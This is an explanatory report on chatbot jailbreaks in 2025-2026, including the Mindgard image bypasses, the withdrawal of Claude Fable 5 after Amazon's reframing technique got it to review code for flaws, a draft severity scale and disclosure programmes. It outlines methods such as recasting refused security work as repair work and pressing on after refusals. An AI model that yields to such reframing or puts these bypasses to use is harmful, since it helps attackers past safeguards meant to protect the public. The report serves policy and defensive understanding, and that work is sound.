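In May 2025 journalists covered research on "dark" language models, which have no safeguards or have lost them, and findings that ordinary chatbots were easy to jailbreak. OECD's *Studies Warn of AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Vulnerability*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, briefly summarises the coverage and says that many chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, "can be easily jailbroken" to produce dangerous and illegal content. The summary is AI-generated, and the OECD notes that it does not represent the organisation's official views.

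This kind of summary could give readers the oversimplified impression that all chatbots are equally easy to break and that developers are making no progress. Anthropic introduced its stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in the same month, and the UK AI Security Institute later found very large differences in how long its experts needed to break different systems.

Discussing dark models and ordinary chatbots together can also cause confusion. A criminal who uses a model without safeguards does not need a jailbreak, so better safeguards on ChatGPT would not stop them. A successful jailbreak of ChatGPT, however, shows a weakness that OpenAI can try to repair.

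The entry also does not clearly distinguish a demonstration from an injury. Its summary says the weakness would be a risk "if exploited", but its explanation classifies the event as an incident because researchers had obtained dangerous knowledge, which it calls "a realized harm, not just a potential one". A reader could easily conclude that someone had been hurt, although the entry describes only researchers testing the systems.

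### June 2026: violent and sexual images

In June 2026 the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British AI security company, had got ChatGPT to produce violent and sexually explicit images. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) explains that the researchers had slightly changed a popular prompt that people used for jokes. OpenAI said it had added measures to block such requests, but the researchers said small changes could still get past them.

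In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the same technique worked on Grok. When Axios tried it, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed.

A few refusals cannot establish that the weakness was gone, though readers might take Axios's failed attempts as proof. If a prompt works one time in ten, for example, five independent attempts will all fail more often than not. Axios did not say how many times it tried. Mindgard's success also does not show that an ordinary user would get a prohibited image on the first try.

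The strength of a model's safeguards varies by subject, so these images also don't show that ChatGPT would readily help with a biological weapon. The case is still serious. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told Axios that someone could adapt the technique to make deepfakes of real people, and in YouGov's poll, 88% opposed letting AI tools make explicit content of real adults without their consent.

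Garraghan also said he suspected, but had not shown, that further testing would reveal images bad enough to prompt a police visit. Mindgard works in AI security, so it benefits when the public takes such weaknesses seriously, but that does not make its demonstrations false.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more recent case. Staff at the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in four tests across two scenarios. The chatbots at first refused, then gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests are enough to show that such failures happen, but far too few to rank the chatbots or estimate how often each one fails.

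### Does publicity teach misuse?

The argument for wide publicity is that developers fix what people find. In 2023 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called "democratized red teaming" one reason the company released its models to the public. Burrell saw jailbreaks as an early warning of how people would use AI in unintended ways. More recently, OpenAI introduced new measures after Mindgard's findings, although the findings might have prompted them without any news coverage.

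Public knowledge of jailbreaking can also prevent misplaced trust. In the UK survey, 23.6% of people who used chatbots at work had connected them to other programs, such as email or office software. An employer who knows that prompts can get past a chatbot's refusals would withhold salary records from it rather than trust it not to reveal them to curious staff.

The argument against publicity is that it spreads working methods to people who could not have invented them. Good evidence supports part of this, since both the UK institute and FAR.AI broke systems with techniques that were already public. Developers can fix a chatbot on their own servers, but not the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a published method for jailbreaking that model may keep working indefinitely.

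Keeping quiet about jailbreaks would do less to stop the simpler ones. Most of the attackers in Cisco Talos's logs just claimed to have permission, and the UK survey suggests that many ordinary users push back as soon as a chatbot refuses, which people can think to do without reading about it in the news.

These arguments conflict less if journalists and researchers separate the fact that a safeguard failed from the instructions for making it fail. Metz described a role-play technique closely enough for a reader to try it. Three years later, Axios reviewed Mindgard's prompt but described it only in general terms. Axios's readers learned just as much about the weakness, but not how to exploit it.

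Researchers can also tell the developer before publishing. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) gives the dates for an earlier finding about sexualised images. Mindgard discovered the weakness on January 1, told OpenAI on January 28 and published on February 19, giving OpenAI 22 days' notice. Advance notice works best when the repair is complete. If small changes to a prompt can get past the repair, as Mindgard said of ChatGPT in June, the original instructions may still help attackers long after the developer has blocked them.

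There are strong reasons to tell people that safeguards can fail, which ones have failed and how serious the results were. Publishing a working prompt is much harder to justify, especially when it could help someone build a weapon or when it targets an open-weight model.

None of the surveys shows whether news stories lead more people to attempt jailbreaks. The UK survey included questions about motives but not about where people got the idea. Developers could investigate this by counting how many users send a published prompt, or a close variation on it, in the weeks before and after a major story.

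## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable AI models, on June 9, 2026. It switched the model off on June 12 to comply with a US government order prompted by a reported jailbreak, and brought it back on July 1 with an extra safeguard. The people involved disagreed about whether anyone had jailbroken the model, and much of the evidence is still private.

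### From release to shutdown

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and officials did not object. In a Miami Herald article, a person close to Anthropic also said the company had worked with the government to test Fable 5 and had received its approval.

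Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for breaking AI models, made the first public claim of a jailbreak soon after the launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots as proof of having obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also released what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt.

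Anthropic denied that Pliny had jailbroken its safety systems. It told SecurityWeek that he had coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, a long-known weakness of nearly all language models, but had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous misuse. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

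Anthropic used the word "jailbreak" more narrowly than most researchers do. If Pliny got answers that Fable 5 had first refused, that was a jailbreak of the model's refusal training. But it would not show that the whole product, with its classifiers, would have helped someone build a weapon. A few screenshots were not enough to judge how useful the answers were.

A finding by Amazon's researchers had much larger consequences. They had got Fable 5 to provide cybersecurity information it was supposed to withhold, and on Thursday, June 11, Amazon contacted administration officials about their report. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concerns himself. She could not establish whether the government had asked Amazon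 to test the model.

At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, describes reports that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken the model. Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

Accounts of what happened on Friday also conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take it down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

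### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The requirement therefore applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for Americans too.

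*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the document as an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department can send one privately to a single company, and the licence requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

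Security professionals objected within days. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which asked the government to lift the controls. The signatories argued that defenders needed the best available models to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. By June 16 nearly 150 security leaders had signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

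### The return, with a stricter filter

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but its letter did not mention Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). For a few days, some organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, while Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. That makes sense if officials trusted those organisations more than they trusted Fable 5's filters.

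Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of the models' "diversion risks", the risk that a controlled product reaches someone who should not have it. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that, in exchange, Anthropic had promised to give government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

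Anthropic also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases.

The 99% figure is for one known technique and does not show how well the classifier would stop a new one. An attacker could also get past it by trying repeatedly, since even a 1% chance of success adds up over many attempts. Anthropic says that in the rare cases the classifier misses, the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker.

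Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, tried both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement does not include that claim.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It did not publish a false-positive rate, so outsiders could not judge how much ordinary work the classifier would disrupt in order to block this technique. The Resilient Cyber article reports that its author triggered the filters while using Fable 5 to look up research on jailbreaks, and the system switched him to Opus 4.8.

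### What Amazon's researchers did

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and set up Microsoft's first bug bounties, has given the most detailed public account of the report. Anthropic showed it to her privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when the researchers presented the task as repair work. They then turned its output into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked, which took several manual steps.

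Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to find it, change the code and check that the change worked, and a model that cannot help with all three is much less useful. She rejected the word "jailbreak" and called the method "Defense Oriented Prompting" in a post quoted in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026).

Anthropic first said, on June 12, that it had seen the technique identify a few minor flaws that were already known. On June 30 it added that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This code may be what Moussouris described as test scripts, since a script can check for a flaw by triggering it. But Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block exploit writing, so this output is the strongest public evidence that the technique got the model to do something more serious than routine repairs.

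### Whether it was a jailbreak

Anthropic's case rests on a comparison with other models. It reported that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also reported that all eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, attackers gained nothing from Fable 5 that they could not already get elsewhere.

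The company had an obvious interest in that result and did not publish the prompts or answers behind it. The open letter makes the same claim about other models, but it is weaker support than its long list of names suggests because, as Moussouris noted, her fellow signatories had not yet read the report. Many of them used AI models for security work every day, so they could judge what such models generally do, but not what Amazon had found.

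Moussouris had read it, and she had experience negotiating international export controls on hacking software. Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, but she said in *The Atlantic* that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the administration's version. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

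The government's concern is easier to understand given that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. If a simple change of wording got past them within two days of launch, an official could reasonably have worried about what a determined attacker would find next, even if this result was harmless. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

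That argument would be stronger if the technique had exposed abilities specific to Mythos, but Anthropic says it did not. The company says the requests that got through were within its safety margin, which covers requests that are probably harmless. Getting such a request through does not show that a clearly harmful one would also get through.

Nolan also cited a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the technique. Semafor could not learn what evidence supported the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company. Good evidence of such use would justify much more urgency than anything in the public record does.

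Xu and colleagues define a jailbreak as a transformation of a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. Fable 5 refused one version of the task and accepted another, so the technique did get past a safeguard. It is harder to say whether the underlying request was harmful, because searching code for flaws helps both attackers and defenders. On June 30, Anthropic wrote that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were "minor". It thus accepted the word "jailbreak", which Moussouris had rejected, but not the danger that Sacks had described.

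"Minor jailbreak" seems the best description of what is publicly known. People mostly disagreed about how much the technique helped an attacker, but the argument over the word "jailbreak" tended to obscure that.

### What the law allowed and what stayed secret

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He distinguished three things the order might control. The model's weights, the numbers that make it up, fit export law most easily, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when someone uses the chatbot. A control on weights alone would mainly affect foreign employees, including some needed to fix the safeguards.

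The government could also argue that dangerous answers are controlled technology. To justify a ban on all foreign access, it would then have to show that Anthropic's filters could not keep those answers from foreigners, which was the point the two sides disputed.

The broadest possibility is that using a model remotely is itself an export. Rozenshtein doubted this because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

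An essay published by the Harvard Law Review points to another difficulty with the theory about answers. The letter required a licence for the two models by name but did not specify any controlled information they might produce. The Commerce Department had previously said that potential access to technology alone does not count as its release.

Export controls may also be poorly suited to AI models. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues that such controls have historically worked far worse on software and data than on physical goods. Moussouris made the related point that the order could not reach foreign or open-weight substitutes with similar abilities.

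The department acted without a formal review by other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs its export bureau, confirmed this to a House committee in July and said no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Reporters and lawyers later revealed parts of the letter. Amazon never published its researchers' report. The public therefore cannot repeat the experiment at the centre of the case and has to rely on summaries by Anthropic, by a reviewer Anthropic chose, and by officials who gave few technical details.

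### The draft severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the fact that governments and companies had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In early July it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. That programme gives trusted organisations access to Mythos for defensive work. Amazon's researchers had written the kind of report that the scale would be used to judge.

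The scale runs from CJS-0 (no severity) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If each step were a factor of five, for example, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

Whoever grades a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for results at the level of an expert, or that greatly speed up an expert's work, with severe consequences if someone misuses them.
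- Breadth is how many different targets or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only a single flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential gets zero.

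The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. The grader can raise that level but never lower it. For instance, the grader can raise it if a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to block the technique.

A technique that scores zero for capability gain scores zero overall. Without this rule, a technique that gave an attacker nothing new could still score points for being broad, easy and well known.

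A jailbreak's severity score depends on when it is assessed. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that found the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak scores zero today because other tools can now find it too. The score also depends on how well other companies protect their models. If several chatbots can be jailbroken to give the same dangerous help, each jailbreak adds little and may get a low score. That is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but low scores would not mean that the public was safe.

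The severity of the June case depended heavily on capability gain. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique had no capability gain and rated CJS-0, but if Sacks was right that it made a cyber weapon usable, the gain was high. Both sides could accept that the technique was easy to find and still disagree about this. With an agreed scale, they would have known to give the same code to other models, but somebody neutral would still have had to run that test.

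### Criticism and a competing proposal

CNAS had proposed its own four-part test a few days earlier. The two overlap, but each has an axis that the other lacks:

| What the axis measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the help is, given what is already available | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request the technique works on | Breadth | Universality |
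| How easily other people can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work it takes to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
| Whether it works for one answer, a conversation or a long task | No separate axis | Depth |

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Fable 5, testers had a jailbreak for single questions within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Depth would have been useful for describing these results.

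CNAS also proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive and assess reports of jailbreaks. The agencies would reproduce each jailbreak, try it on models from different companies, and match the response to its severity, from a simple repair to identity checks or a complete shutdown. This process could have tested Anthropic's main claim before the Commerce Department acted on the assumption that it was false.

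Resilient Cyber calls Anthropic's four criteria a solid start but objects to who controls them. The companies that maintain the scale also have their own products scored on it, so they have a reason to prefer low scores. Resilient Cyber would rather have the scale maintained by an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. The article's writer is a founding member of OWASP's own project to score AI vulnerabilities, so he is not neutral on this point.

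His other criticism draws on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which has rated ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. Organisations often used those ratings to decide what to repair first, although a rating does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer matters. A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way, because the same technique is much more dangerous against a model that can change a company's live systems than against one that answers customers' questions.

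No other developer appears to have adopted Anthropic's scale. In late November 2026 the company still called it an early draft on its page. Anthropic uses similar language about its own products. In September, for example, it reported that it had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1.

### Where to report a jailbreak

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme for reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks on HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports of security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe the programme's terms in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, though Anthropic does not pay for reports. Submitters can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other companies whose models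 it affects.

People who find a jailbreak for chemical or biological weapons have fewer options. Anthropic and OpenAI run paid programmes, but participants must be accepted and must sign agreements not to discuss their findings without permission. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the Fable 5 shutdown, since biological misuse is no less dangerous.

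Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) offer less, excluding jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google has argued that such programmes are the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work by people from several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, noting that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

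Researchers also take a legal risk, because trying to obtain harmful answers usually violates a developer's terms of use. The developer may have a legal reason to stay silent, because if it acknowledges a dangerous flaw and someone later exploits it, that acknowledgment could help a victim prove negligence.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to immediately start publishing the criteria they use to grade reports, accepting reports all year, and sharing data on jailbreaks with one another. They also want an immediate change to non-disclosure agreements, which should cover working prompts and harmful answers but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a fixed waiting period.

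For the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, and specialists would grade it against a common standard. The clearing house would notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, allow a limited period for repairs, and then help the researcher publish. It would also pay rewards from a developer-supported fund and publish how long each company takes to fix its models.

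They follow the example of the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's process, though it depends on developers choosing to take part.

This system suits jailbreaks less well than software flaws. A software company can often remove a flaw completely, but an AI developer that blocks one wording of a jailbreak may leave others that work, so it is harder to tell when publication is safe. A clearing house would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and foreign governments would want to steal. These are reasons to limit what it stores and publishes, but under the present arrangement a researcher who emails a developer may still get no answer.

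In July, Pliny claimed to have an unpublished technique that works on all models. Outsiders cannot check a technique they have not seen, and publishing it would hand it to attackers. The claim would have been a good test for a clearing house, which could receive the technique in confidence and try it on models from several companies. Anthropic's HackerOne programme would let Pliny share a finding with other developers, but it covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks of Anthropic's model.

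Better reporting channels alone would probably not have prevented the events of June. Amazon had no difficulty reaching Anthropic and the White House, but it had no one whom both trusted to say how serious its finding was.

### What officials and the public understood

The programmer Willison blamed the order on non-technical decision-makers. He wrote that they had heard for months that models able to carry out cyberattacks were uniquely dangerous, and now seemed ready to ban any model that could help people secure their code. One official's comment to Axios fits this explanation. The official said other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That comment is about the underlying model's abilities and does not address whether Amazon's technique had unlocked them.

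Other explanations fit the same facts. Officials may have understood that the technique was minor and acted because Anthropic would not pause the model while they investigated. Or they may have had evidence they could not publish. The administration was also already in a dispute with Anthropic. It had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned in a statement to CyberScoop whether security concerns or hostility towards the company had driven the decision (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). Sacks denied any connection with the military dispute.

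The order is also weak evidence of what officials in general knew about jailbreaks. CAISI is part of the department that issued the order, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought highly of even the original safeguards. The people who made the decision on June 12 may not have heard the researchers' views, or may have heard them and not been persuaded.

The case provides even less evidence about what the public knows. Many politicians abroad took it as a lesson about dependence on American technology, which had little to do with jailbreaks. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, pointed out that hospitals and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it was withdrawn. Someone who followed the story through their comments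 would have learned almost nothing about why safeguards fail.

News reports also gave readers conflicting descriptions of the central event. On June 13 Fortune ran Moussouris's denial in a headline, and the next day another Fortune article referred to "the jailbreak Amazon discovered" without qualification. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) left "jailbreak" out of its headline but used it in the first sentence. A careful reader could have worked out that the experts disagreed, but would have struggled to learn that a technique can get past a filter without giving an attacker any new ability.

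CyberScoop ended its report by quoting two poll results, one on support for AI regulation and the other on people's main worries about AI. Neither concerned jailbreaks. Without a survey of the same people about safeguards before and after June 12, nobody can tell whether the shutdown left the public better informed or only more worried.
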